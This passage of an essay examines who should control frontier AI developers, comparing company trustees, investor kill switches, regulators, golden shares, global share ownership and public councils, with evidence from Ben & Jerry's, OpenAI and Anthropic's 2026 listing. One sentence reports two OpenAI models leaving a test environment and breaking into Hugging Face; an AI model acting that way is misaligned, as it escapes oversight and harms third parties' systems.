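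Cohen also says that Magnum is destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump, while Magnum calls the brand a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). The founders want to separate the brand from Magnum, and the campaign was still going on in December (Brady, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, 2026). *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman, 2026) reports that Magnum's quarterly revenue nevertheless rose by more than 12 percent. That figure covers all of Magnum's brands, so it is weak evidence about Ben & Jerry's, but the quarrel has not visibly hurt the new owner.

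### Did the guardians cause the damage?

The directors cost Unilever money, took up its lawyers' time and damaged goodwill, but nobody has shown that they cost it billions. Unilever published disappointing results around the time of the announcement, and one news report that Fried and Reiter cite linked the fall in its shares to rising commodity prices. Fried and Reiter also mention the chief executive's departure, but that followed a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The sales by pension funds were small. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1 percent of a company then worth about $150 billion.

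How much the directors harmed the mission depends on what the mission was. They failed badly if they wanted to end sales in the territories, but came closer if they wanted Ben & Jerry's itself to take no part in those sales, because Zinger is no longer its licensee and did not receive the English trademarks. They also won promises worth at least $25 million for causes they supported, though they say Unilever broke some of those promises. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

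Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision fell outside the company's historical mission, which focused on matters such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone for cows. Yet the company's articles also refer to eliminating injustice in "international communities". Both readings are plausible, which supports their broader point that guardians who choose their own successors can gradually give a vague mission a meaning its founders never discussed. In this case, however, Cohen has sided with the guardians.

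A more serious difficulty is that the directors may have failed because they had too little power. They could announce a withdrawal, but Unilever controlled the business and could give it to Zinger. Directors with full control could have let the licence expire. Guardians may therefore need clear authority over a few decisions and the means to enforce it. Legal authority alone may not be enough, since OpenAI's board had full legal control and still gave way when most of the staff threatened to leave.

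It is also unclear whether the owner ever lacked the power to remove Ben & Jerry's directors, since Magnum removed three of them by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of this move is in dispute and that for over four years everyone, including Unilever, had acted as if nobody could remove the directors. If the courts side with Magnum, the owner may have had a kill switch all along, but it could not have deterred anyone while nobody knew it existed.

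### The kill switch and its price

Fried and Reiter favour a kill switch mainly as a deterrent. Guardians who know that a large majority of shareholders can dismiss them will avoid extreme or eccentric decisions, and the high threshold protects them from a few angry shareholders. Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use the switch when humanity is really in danger, because they would either agree with the guardians or fear public anger and government intervention. Their paper came out before Anthropic listed and moved its override from investors to the founders and employees.

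They also admit that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. How much this matters depends on who would suffer from a mistake. Suppose independent trustees choose an AI company's board, which wants to delay a new model by six months for safety tests. The delay would cost investors $4 billion in lost sales. Releasing the model now could cause a disaster that would cost investors $20 billion and everybody else $100 billion. The tests would remove that danger.

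| Chance of disaster | Investors' expected loss from releasing now | Everyone's expected loss, including investors' | Investors prefer | Best for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion | Release | Release |
| 10% | $2 billion | $12 billion | Release | Delay |
| 25% | $5 billion | $30 billion | Delay | Delay |

Investors prefer to release the model whenever their own expected loss is below the $4 billion cost of waiting, which is true up to a 20 percent chance of disaster. For society as a whole, the delay is worthwhile above about 3.3 percent. At 2 percent, the trustees are too cautious, and investors do no harm by dismissing them. At 25 percent, investors would choose the delay even without trustees. Independent trustees are useful only between 3.3 and 20 percent, where they are right to delay and investors have a financial reason to remove them.

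If the risk of disaster were 10 percent, investors would still dismiss the trustees unless they expected public anger over the dismissal to cost them another $2 billion. It might cost that much if the trustees explained their reasons publicly. Investors who own many other companies would also accept the delay at a lower risk. If a disaster would cost them a further $30 billion elsewhere, they would accept the delay at any risk above 8 percent.

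The switch can change the decision even if no one uses it. Trustees who put the risk at 10 percent know that investors will tolerate a delay costing at most $2 billion, so they may look for tests that take three months instead of six. This is an improvement if the shorter tests work just as well. If they don't, the company releases a dangerous model, and outsiders see no sign that the trustees were under pressure.

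If investors need four months to call a meeting and collect the votes to dismiss the trustees, the trustees can delay a release briefly but not ban it permanently. A company could lengthen that period, or let investors dismiss the trustees but have someone else choose the replacements. Either rule would keep some check on foolish trustees while making it harder for investors to force a quick release.

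The example favors the trustees because it assumes that no rival releases an equally dangerous model during the six months. If one does, the public gains little and investors still lose their $4 billion. Fried and Reiter make this point about the whole industry, arguing that companies without guardians will rush to take the opportunities that a guarded company gives up. The objection is strong when several companies are closely matched, but weaker when one is far ahead or when the danger comes from a flaw in its particular model.

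### What would settle the matter

Defenders of guardians can fairly object that there are too few cases to judge. Only two companies have had guardians whom investors were thought unable to dismiss. If such arrangements failed only half the time, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both would fail. Ben & Jerry's went about twenty years without an open conflict, and quiet successes attract less attention than lawsuits.

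There is also no comparison group. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but such directors can cause other harm, for example by closing the Waterbury factory or releasing a model too early. A fair test would count those harms too. It would also define "too little" and "too much" in advance, because otherwise almost any behaviour by guardians could confirm the theory.

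Researchers are a long way from a statistical answer. Suppose 40 percent of companies with irremovable guardians have a crisis within ten years, compared with 20 percent of those with a kill switch. By the usual significance standards, researchers would need about 80 companies of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the true figures were 80 and 20 percent, about ten of each might be enough. Even that is far more companies than exist, and Fried and Reiter predict that few will choose irremovable guardians.

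A few well-documented decisions could provide more evidence in the meantime. The most useful case would be one in which guardians held back a profitable model and published their reasons and their estimate of the danger, and a rival then released a similar model. If the danger proved real, and investors had tried to dismiss the guardians for predicting it, that would be strong evidence against the kill switch. If nothing went wrong in many such cases, investors would have good evidence that the guardians were wasting their money.

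## The view that control belongs with public authorities or a wide body of owners

Anthropic's trustees choose one another, as did most of the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's. Someone can agree that investing in a company gives investors no authority over the public and still object to the company's own appointees having that authority. One group of proposals leaves profits with investors and gives public bodies the final decision on releases. Another keeps profits and votes together and tries to spread both as widely as possible.

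### Why profit keeps winning

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the nonprofit board that dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 and soon had to take him back. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, both cautiously hoping that OpenAI's structure would be a blueprint for responsible developers. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation.

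They were describing a fight they had lost, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, rejected their account. A single defeat could also come from bad luck or bad judgment, so supporters of this view have to give a reason to expect profit motives to prevail repeatedly.

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments even when their shareholders care about them. Suppose a million people each own one $100 share in a careful AI company. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to save money by dropping the safety tests. Each shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent this if the decision were theirs alone. But if the chance that one share settles the outcome is 1 in 10,000, refusing the offer is worth only 10 cents to each shareholder and means giving up a $10 gain,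 so everyone sells.

In a company with five such shareholders, each would have about a 38 percent chance of casting the deciding vote if the other four were equally likely to vote either way. Refusing would then be worth about $375 to each shareholder, so they would keep the tests. In the larger company, managers who foresee the bid may drop the tests before it is made, to keep their jobs.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI developers guarded against shareholders but overlooked a greater danger from "superstakeholders", its term for staff and technology partners who also hold shares. OpenAI and Anthropic gave shares to both groups. These groups want profit as much as any investor does, and they can cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

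Employees on a fixed salary have some reason to favour caution, because they could lose their jobs if a reckless company fails. Owning shares changes their incentives, because they also gain when the company's value rises. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which turned $1 million of an employee's shares into roughly $2.8 million. The chapter's account of what motivated OpenAI's staff in 2023 is only speculation, and some of them may simply have trusted Altman, but those with shares did have a financial incentive.

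Anthropic's listing has since brought in scattered shareholders like those in Hart and Zingales's theory. A hostile bidder can't take control by winning them over one by one, because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote. But the founders' votes can't stop engineers from leaving or a supplier from asking for better terms.

The chapter considers some remedies inside the company. A developer could grant employees extra shares after three years if it met its safety goals, but safety would have to be measured, and some dangers might appear only after employees had sold the shares. It could also take out loans that turn into shares if it abandons its mission, which would shrink the existing owners' stakes, but few lenders want such terms. The chapter concludes that if citizens believe AI seriously threatens society, "they should not leave it to private ordering to solve the problem".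 Private ordering here means the contracts and charters that companies write for themselves.

A regulator is harder to pressure in this way because its officials do not need to own shares in the developer, and the developer's engineers cannot remove them by threatening to join a competitor. But a government that relies on one company's models for its cyber defences also has something to lose if that company stops cooperating.

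### A public power to say no

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed taking some decisions away from companies like Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes it, control over a model would change as follows:

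1. The company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and shares sensitive findings with regulators or independent evaluators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the model for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
3. Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" work inside the company and examine its safety practices.
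4. If the risk to the public is unacceptable, the government can block the release or even the training, through a defined administrative process.

Investors could still replace the board, but no new board could approve a release that the government had blocked.

Amodei wants a law because a single careless company can endanger the public even if all the others behave well. A law can also make it easier for a company to be cautious. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone loses six weeks of progress and some of its lead. If every rival has to wait too, its shareholders still lose the six weeks, but the company keeps its lead.

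The European Union already has part of this power. Since August 2, 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request documents and information. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model through the developer's interface or the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. Under *Article 93*, it can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

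Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion in a year, so its largest fine would be about $2 billion. A company that expected an early release to bring in an extra $4 billion could still profit after paying the fine. But Delaware law forbids directors to reason this way, and an order to withdraw the model would cut off the European part of those sales.

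The European powers are narrower than the ones Amodei wants, because none of the measures in Article 93 expressly stops a company from training a model. Both sets of powers would leave most questions about a model's values to the company. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation, cybersecurity, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. These duties rule out some behaviour, but they don't settle how a model should answer a question on which reasonable people disagree.

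### The golden share

A government can also hold its veto as a shareholder, through a golden share. This single share lets its holder block certain decisions and carries little or no claim on profits. British governments used golden shares in the 1980s to prevent unwelcome takeovers of the state companies they sold.

In the invented company with 100 nonvoting shares and one voting share, a government could hold a 102nd share that let it veto the release of any model that failed a published safety test. The investors would still receive every dividend, and the trustee would still choose every director.

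The American government acquired a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for about $15 billion. U.S. Steel now needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production or jobs abroad, or cut its promised investment. For some years it also needs consent to close certain plants. Its charter gives the power to consent to Donald Trump by name, or to someone he designates, while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterward.

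In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary said that the government would use its veto. Nippon had agreed to the share that carries this veto in order to complete the purchase, so by the standard for new investors it had little reason to complain. The public has more reason to worry, because the holder of a veto can ask for favours in return for consent. A president who can keep a steel plant open to please voters could use a veto over an AI developer for similar ends, for example by approving a release only if the model spoke more kindly of the president.

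Since 2002 the EU's Court of Justice has ruled against many golden shares because they discourage investors from other member states and so restrict the free movement of capital. The court ruled against a French requirement that anyone who wanted more than a set part of the oil company Elf Aquitaine get the government's approval in advance. The rules gave no criteria for granting approval. On the same day the court upheld Belgium's power over two companies that supplied and transported gas. The Belgian government could oppose only particular decisions that threatened energy supplies, it had to act by a strict deadline, and the companies could challenge it in court.

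These rulings describe a veto whose cost investors can estimate, though they do not bind the United States. Investors can work out roughly how often a developer's models will fail a published test for helping to make biological weapons. They cannot predict what future ministers will consider contrary to the national interest, so they will pay less for a company subject to a veto on that ground. The defined process Amodei demands would help investors estimate the cost of a veto and protect companies from arbitrary decisions.

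The holder of a golden share need not be a government. *Shared Code*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology, suggests that an outside organisation committed to certain values could hold the share and block specific violations of the company's mission. This would keep the veto away from politicians, but it would also create another overseer whom the public did not choose.

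### Selling shares to the world

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model called Open Global Investment. Companies would keep developing AGI, and people and institutions around the world could buy shares in them. Governments would regulate these companies, probably much more closely than ordinary businesses. Bostrom compares this model with a government-run programme like the Manhattan Project.

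The model is arguably realistic because it needs few new institutions. Stock exchanges, company law and property rights already exist, and governments would not have to pay for the research. Founders, staff and investors would probably fight a state takeover, but they have good reason to accept more shareholders.

The model is also more inclusive than a national project, which would give foreigners neither profits nor votes. A Brazilian pension fund or the government of Kenya could own part of a listed American developer. People who own part of the leading company have less to fear from its success. Bostrom adds that a dangerous plan would need the agreement of both the company and its home government, whereas a state programme would need only the government's. An advisory commission convened by OpenAI also worried about relying on the state alone. According to Newsday, its convener, Daniel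 Zingale, thought AI too important to entrust to any one sector, including government.

If people got votes by buying shares, votes would follow wealth. The poorest half of the world's adults own roughly 2 percent of its wealth. If they bought AI shares in that proportion, they would have 2 percent of the votes, compared with 50 percent in an election. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at its listing price, so 1 percent of the company cost about $14 billion, close to Rwanda's annual GDP. Even if Rwanda bought that stake, it would have little say, because Anthropic's founders can outvote all the public shareholders together.

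Spreading the shares could still change what shareholders want. In the earlier example of a six-month delay, investors preferred to release the model unless the chance of disaster was above 20 percent, because most of the harm would fall on other people. If shares were spread widely enough that shareholders also bore half of that harm, they would prefer to wait at any risk above 5.7 percent. If everyone had an equal stake, the threshold would fall to 3.3 percent, above which waiting is best for everyone together.

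Hart and Zingales's theory counts against wide ownership, because the more widely a company spreads its shares, the less each vote matters and the easier it is for a shareholder to take the money and feel no responsibility. Large funds could vote on behalf of millions of small owners and weigh the harm to all of them, but the fund managers would hold the power, and most savers do not choose a fund for its managers' views on AI safety.

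Some critics reject the model as unfair because it would let founders and early investors, who these critics think made the technology more dangerous, keep enormous gains from it. Bostrom replies that governments should hesitate to punish people for investing under the rules of the time, and that the model allows higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes above a trillion dollars. A rate near 100 percent would be confiscation and would contradict the model.

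Selling shares to the world also risks giving developers more money to race with. Buyers could avoid this by purchasing only existing shares from other investors, since that money does not go to the company. They would get the same votes, but if their purchases raised the share price, the company could still raise money more cheaply later.

### Public seats on company boards

In *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project proposes giving the public a role in governing a company without requiring people to buy shares. It suggests a stakeholder council of experts and members of the public who take turns serving. The council could hold a board seat, much as workers in large German companies elect some of the directors, or work under a contract, like the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about posts. Its conclusions could be binding or advisory. Separate juries of specialists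 could score how serious a model's test results were and judge when the company had crossed a threshold.

On a board of seven, one director's vote decides the outcome only when the other six split evenly. The seat would be more useful as a source of information, because the council's director would see the same papers as the other directors. Confidentiality rules would limit what that director could tell the council, so the contract would have to specify what the council itself may read.

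Councils are better suited to deciding a model's values than to deciding when to release it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) includes collective fine-tuning, in which public input helps shape a model's later training. A group of ordinary people could spend several weekends considering how a model should discuss assisted dying and reach a useful view. But they would struggle to judge whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. They would also need a way to check that training had followed their advice.

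*Shared Code* also recommends giving employees more influence. It cites the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. But employees with valuable shares are what the *Harvard Law Review* chapter calls superstakeholders, and *Shared Code* concedes that large financial rewards may stop them from acting in the public interest. A council whose members own no shares would be more independent.

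A company can also consult the public and then ignore the answer. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* contrasts OpenAI's public commitment to democratic input with its $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. A person can support both, but the people consulted had no power over the contract. Unless a council has a vote or an enforceable contract, a company can treat its conclusions as mere opinion research.

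### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who chooses the deciders? | Which decisions do they take? | What information do they get? | Who enforces the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company trustees, as at Anthropic | The company's board at first, then the trustees themselves | Choosing most directors | What they request from the company, plus early notice of some actions | The company and certain long-standing stockholders, under the 2023 rules |
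| Regulator under Amodei's proposal | Elected politicians | Blocking releases and training | Risk assessments, test results and reports from evaluators inside the company | The government, through a defined process |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling models | Documents and access to the model | The Commission, through fines, and the EU's courts |
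| State golden share | The government in office | Only the decisions named in the charter | What the charter or a contract provides | The government, through the courts if necessary |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Electing directors and approving a sale | Mainly public filings | Shareholders, through votes and lawsuits, alongside regulators |
| Stakeholder council | A lottery, an appointing body or both | Advice, or one vote on the board | Board papers if it has a seat | Whoever can enforce the contract, or nobody if it only advises |

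Capped returns and windfall commitments have no row because they leave the deciders in place.

Public authorities do best on enforcement, because they can punish a company that ignores them without its shareholders' permission. They also give outsiders a way to complain. 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that any person or company can complain to the European Commission's AI Office about suspected breaches. Under the 2023 rules, someone harmed by lax trustees at Anthropic had no comparable right.

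Public authorities are weaker on information. 高 also reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of a serious incident from "a company blog post". In that incident, two OpenAI models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A regulator with wide formal powers can therefore know less than a trustee who talks informally with the executives. Evaluators inside the company would narrow that gap if they reported to the authority and not only to the company.

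The designs cover different decisions, so a country could use several at once. A regulator could decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a council could advise on the model's values, and trustees or shareholders could choose the directors. Each additional body makes it harder for one captured or foolish group to do great harm, but it also gives companies and officials more chances to blame someone else when something goes wrong.

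### Governments that are captured, slow or far away

Critics on opposite sides say that companies will capture the regulator, so that it serves the industry it oversees. When Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Strict rules could have this effect because large companies can afford tests that might ruin a small competitor.

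Others fear that the rules will be too weak. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said developers are responsible for safety and called fears about AI a "panic". *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, accuses Sacks, a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, of steering policy to the industry's benefit. Sacks could sincerely hold his view on safety even if he owned no shares, but a public official who decides on releases should have no money at stake in them, just as Anthropic's trustees have none.

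AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises a group of proposals in which the state sets safety goals and licenses private organisations that compete to certify developers. These inspectors would not remove the problem, because one who fails too many models may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. The state could prevent this by assigning inspectors to companies. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, which would make insurers pay for disasters they had underestimated, though an insurer can't pay for damage that exceeds its funds.

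The possibility of capture is a reason to design a public veto carefully, but not a reason to prefer company trustees. A government department publishes its decisions, and courts and opposition politicians can challenge them. A developer that can influence such a department will probably find it easier to influence five trustees who meet in private. Toner and McCauley also warned of capture, but still wanted governments to act.

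A more serious difficulty is that public authorities act slowly. In *Why companies should be leading on AI governance* (2018), the governance researcher Jade Leung listed the usual reasons for leaving governance to states, including their legitimacy, their power to make laws and their supposed incentive to provide public goods, but thought states ill-equipped for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until two years later. The Commission's evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

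A new law may take even longer in the United States. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

Although a legislature can spend years creating an authority, the authority can then take each decision within weeks. The risks of a missed deadline depend on the default rule. If a company may release a model unless the authority objects within 30 days, an understaffed regulator exposes the public to danger. If the company must wait for approval, the same regulator costs investors money and may keep a useful medical tool from patients. Requiring approval makes sense for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, and the 30-day rule makes sense for the rest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly calls for a power to block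 models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, while warning against overly broad regulatory power.

Governments also answer to their own citizens, but a model's effects cross borders. The EU can partly overcome this because its rules cover foreign developers that sell in Europe, few of which will want to give up that market. But if the Commission withdraws a model from Europe, criminals elsewhere can still use it to attack a European hospital. Only a government with authority over the developer or its computers can directly stop a model's training, and for many leading models that is the US government.

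Agreements between governments could help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei supports coordination on safety with China and praises a new hotline for reporting incidents, but wants to keep China from buying advanced chips. American voters may like that combination, but it offers little to people in countries that are neither rivals nor allies. Under Open Global Investment, a Kenyan teacher could at least buy a share in an American developer, but still couldn't vote for the government that decides whether the developer may train its next model.

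## Do investors buy shares without votes, and what influence do they keep?

A company can hand control to trustees or founders only if people will still invest in it. Critics of separation expect investors without votes to pay much less or go elsewhere, while defenders expect them to accept a price that reflects how the people in control are likely to behave. Others doubt that votes matter much, because a company that depends on an investor for money or computing power may do what that investor wants anyway.

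### Shares with few votes or none

*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) dates the first nonvoting common stock in the United States to 1898, when the International Silver Company authorised it. Many companies did the same in the 1920s, but objections from critics, including Adolf Berle, led the New York Stock Exchange to refuse to list nonvoting stock by 1926. Since 1994, American exchanges have shared a rule that lets a company list with several classes of shares but forbids it from reducing existing shareholders' votes once listed. New investors can decide for themselves whether to buy shares with fewer or no votes.

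Google's nonvoting shares show that a small shareholder's vote may be worth little. In 2014, Google gave its shareholders a new nonvoting Class C share for each share they held. Class A shares have one vote each and the same claim on profits as Class C. Both trade on the stock market, so the difference between their prices is what investors pay for a vote. To settle a lawsuit, Google had agreed to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded more than 1 percent below Class A on average in the first year, and it paid them about $522 million. In some later years, Class C shares traded at the same price as Class A or higher.

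However, Google's founders already held most of the votes through a third class of shares, so Class A votes could not change any outcome. In a model by Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026), which Adams and Ferreira review, an extra vote is worth nothing to a large shareholder who can already decide the result, and the price of a vote usually understates the total value of voting rights. Google's price gap of about 1 percent reflects the value of votes that could not affect the result. Investors might pay far more for votes that could replace the board.

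Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, raised about $3.4 billion in 2017 by selling the public only nonvoting shares. Davis Polk's *S&P Dow Jones reopens its indices to companies with multiple share classes* describes how the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, then lobbied the companies that compile stock market indexes. The council argued that index funds, which buy whatever an index contains, would have to own shares that weakened oversight of companies.

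S&P Dow Jones Indices responded by closing the S&P 500 and its sister indexes to new companies with more than one class of shares, though existing members could stay. Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that other index providers were less strict, and that the ban excluded even some companies that gave their investors equal votes. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) lifted the ban in April 2023 after consulting investors. Chief Investment Officer's *CII Opposes Admitting Dual-Class Stock to S&P Indexes* reports that the council had opposed the change.

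During the ban, founders were evidently willing to give up a place in the index to keep their votes, and other buyers took the shares. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, reports that 12 percent of American companies that listed in 2016, the year before the ban, had more than one class of shares. The figure was between 20 and 33 percent in each year from 2017 to 2022. In 2025 it was 41 percent overall and 48 percent among technology companies. Now that the ban has ended, some of the demand comes from index funds that have to buy the shares, so their purchases are weak evidence of what investors think of missing votes.

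Ritter also measures what happened to people who bought at the end of the first day's trading and held the shares for up to three years:

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, several classes | 309 | 42.7% | 18.6 points higher |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 19.7% | 2.4 points lower |
| Other, several classes | 615 | 22.9% | 12.1 points lower |
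| Other, one class | 5,304 | 17.0% | 13.8 points lower |

The last column compares each company with one of similar size and a similar ratio of market value to book value. Buyers of technology shares with weak votes did very well, while buyers of non-technology shares with weak votes did about as badly as other buyers of new listings.

Founders with the most promising technology companies have the most bargaining power, so they are the ones who can insist on keeping control. The high value of their companies therefore does not show that withholding votes makes a company more valuable. Most of the public shares in these companies also carried some votes, though fewer than the founders' shares.

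Later returns also cannot show whether investors paid less at the start, because buyers who expect a structure to cost them money can pay less for the shares and still earn the usual return. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) found roughly this pattern in 2,622 American listings from the 1990s, including 253 companies with two classes of shares. From the first day, the two-class companies sold at lower prices relative to their earnings, but their later returns were not unusually low. The insiders who sold the shares bore the cost of the structure, as Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts.

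### How the wedge affects a company's value

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) built the first full panel of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the cash-flow rights, a wedge of 20 percentage points. Companies with a larger wedge generally had a lower Tobin's q (market value divided by the value of assets).

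A wedge can grow because insiders have more votes or because they own less of the profits. When the study separated the two, company value rose with the insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. Companies do not choose their share structures at random, so Gompers and colleagues also tried to estimate causal effects using facts about each company when it listed, such as whether it bore a person's name. The effect of votes then almost disappeared, while the effect of profit shares generally remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt the method, since a company named after its founder probably differs in other ways too, but they point out that only the benefit of a large profit share appeared in every version of the test.

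Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) studied how the valuation of dual-class companies changes as they age. They matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar industry, size and profitability. At the end of the first year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of about 14 percent. After adjusting for other differences, the premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 in q from the seventh.

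Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the early premium. Over the first eight years, insiders' average stake in the profits fell from 44 to 34 percent while their wedge rose from 15 to 23 points, and the later discount was concentrated in companies whose wedge had widened. Kim and Michaely (2019), who followed 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015, found that young companies had a similar premium of roughly 9 percent, which faded as they aged. Share prices rose by 4.4 percent when mature companies gave up their second class of shares, but did not rise when young companies did so.

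Investors thus seem to welcome a young founder with secure control and a large stake, but to lose enthusiasm for one who keeps the votes after selling much of the stock. The evidence is only suggestive. Adams and Ferreira consider the research inconclusive on whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value, and the early premium could mean that fashionable companies get both high prices and the terms their founders want.

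### Why trustees are not like founders

Insiders in these studies typically owned a third or more of the profits, while Anthropic's trustees own none. If a delay reduced a company's value by $1 billion, a founder with 40 percent of the profits would lose $400 million, a founder with 2 percent would lose $20 million, and a trustee would lose nothing. The reason for having trustees is that they have no financial stake, but this also means investors can't rely on the trustees' own finances to keep them from wasting money.

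If value rises with the controller's stake, a company under trustees should sell for less than one under a founder. That is a large extrapolation, because none of these studies followed companies whose controllers owned nothing. It also overlooks that trustees who do not run the company and cannot share in its profits have fewer ways to use it to benefit themselves. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied 503 dual-class companies and found signs that insiders were doing this. Where insiders' votes most exceeded their profit share, chief executives earned more, and investors thought less of the company's acquisitions and valued its spare cash less. Trustees could still fail to stop an executive who uses the company this way.

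According to some theories, separating votes from profits makes it easier to replace a poor controller, because a better one needs to buy fewer shares to take over. Adams and Ferreira point out that the new controller may then own too little stock to care about the company's value. These theories also have little bearing on Anthropic, where buying shares on the market gives nobody control of the trust's share or the founders'.

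The studies apply better to Anthropic's founders than to its trustees, because the founders own part of the company. They have pledged to give away most of their shares, which would widen the gap between their voting power and their economic stake. At other companies, this kind of widening preceded a discount, which appeared around the seventh year. For Anthropic, that would be late 2033. Investors may judge founders more kindly for donating their shares than for selling them to buy something else, but either way the founders have less to lose from a bad decision.

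### Anthropic's sale in November 2026

Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), above its planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). When the sale closed two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock.

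Seven other companies bought 313 million nonvoting Class N shares at the same time for about $26 billion. The buyers were the chip designers AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, the memory maker Micron, an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and Google and Microsoft. They paid $83 a share, the same price as a voting share.

There are several reasons to doubt that these purchases prove investors put no value on votes. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so a Class A vote at Anthropic, like one at Google, can rarely change an outcome. The buyers can also sell to people who will be able to vote, because Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, according to Anthropic's registration statement. Most of the seven buyers also earn money from Anthropic in other ways. And Zinner reports that Google's purchase of about $10 billion and AMD's of $2.5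 billion counted towards financing they had agreed to earlier.

The public offering is better evidence that investors will buy shares with weak votes, because thousands of buyers had no other business with Anthropic. They paid $93.5 billion for shares that cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes, in a company where a trust chooses the other directors. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, puts the company's resulting value at about $1.5 trillion, compared with $965 billion at its last private share sale in May.

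It is much harder to tell what the structure cost. Axios had predicted that some investors might discount the stock because of Anthropic's public purpose, but nobody can observe what the same shares would have sold for on the same day with ordinary votes and no trust. If that price were $87.37, the discount would be 5 percent, and Anthropic would have given up about $4.8 billion on the Class A shares it sold. A discount of that size could easily go undetected, because the planned range of $70 to $78 was itself 11 percent wide and the final price was 12 percent above its midpoint.

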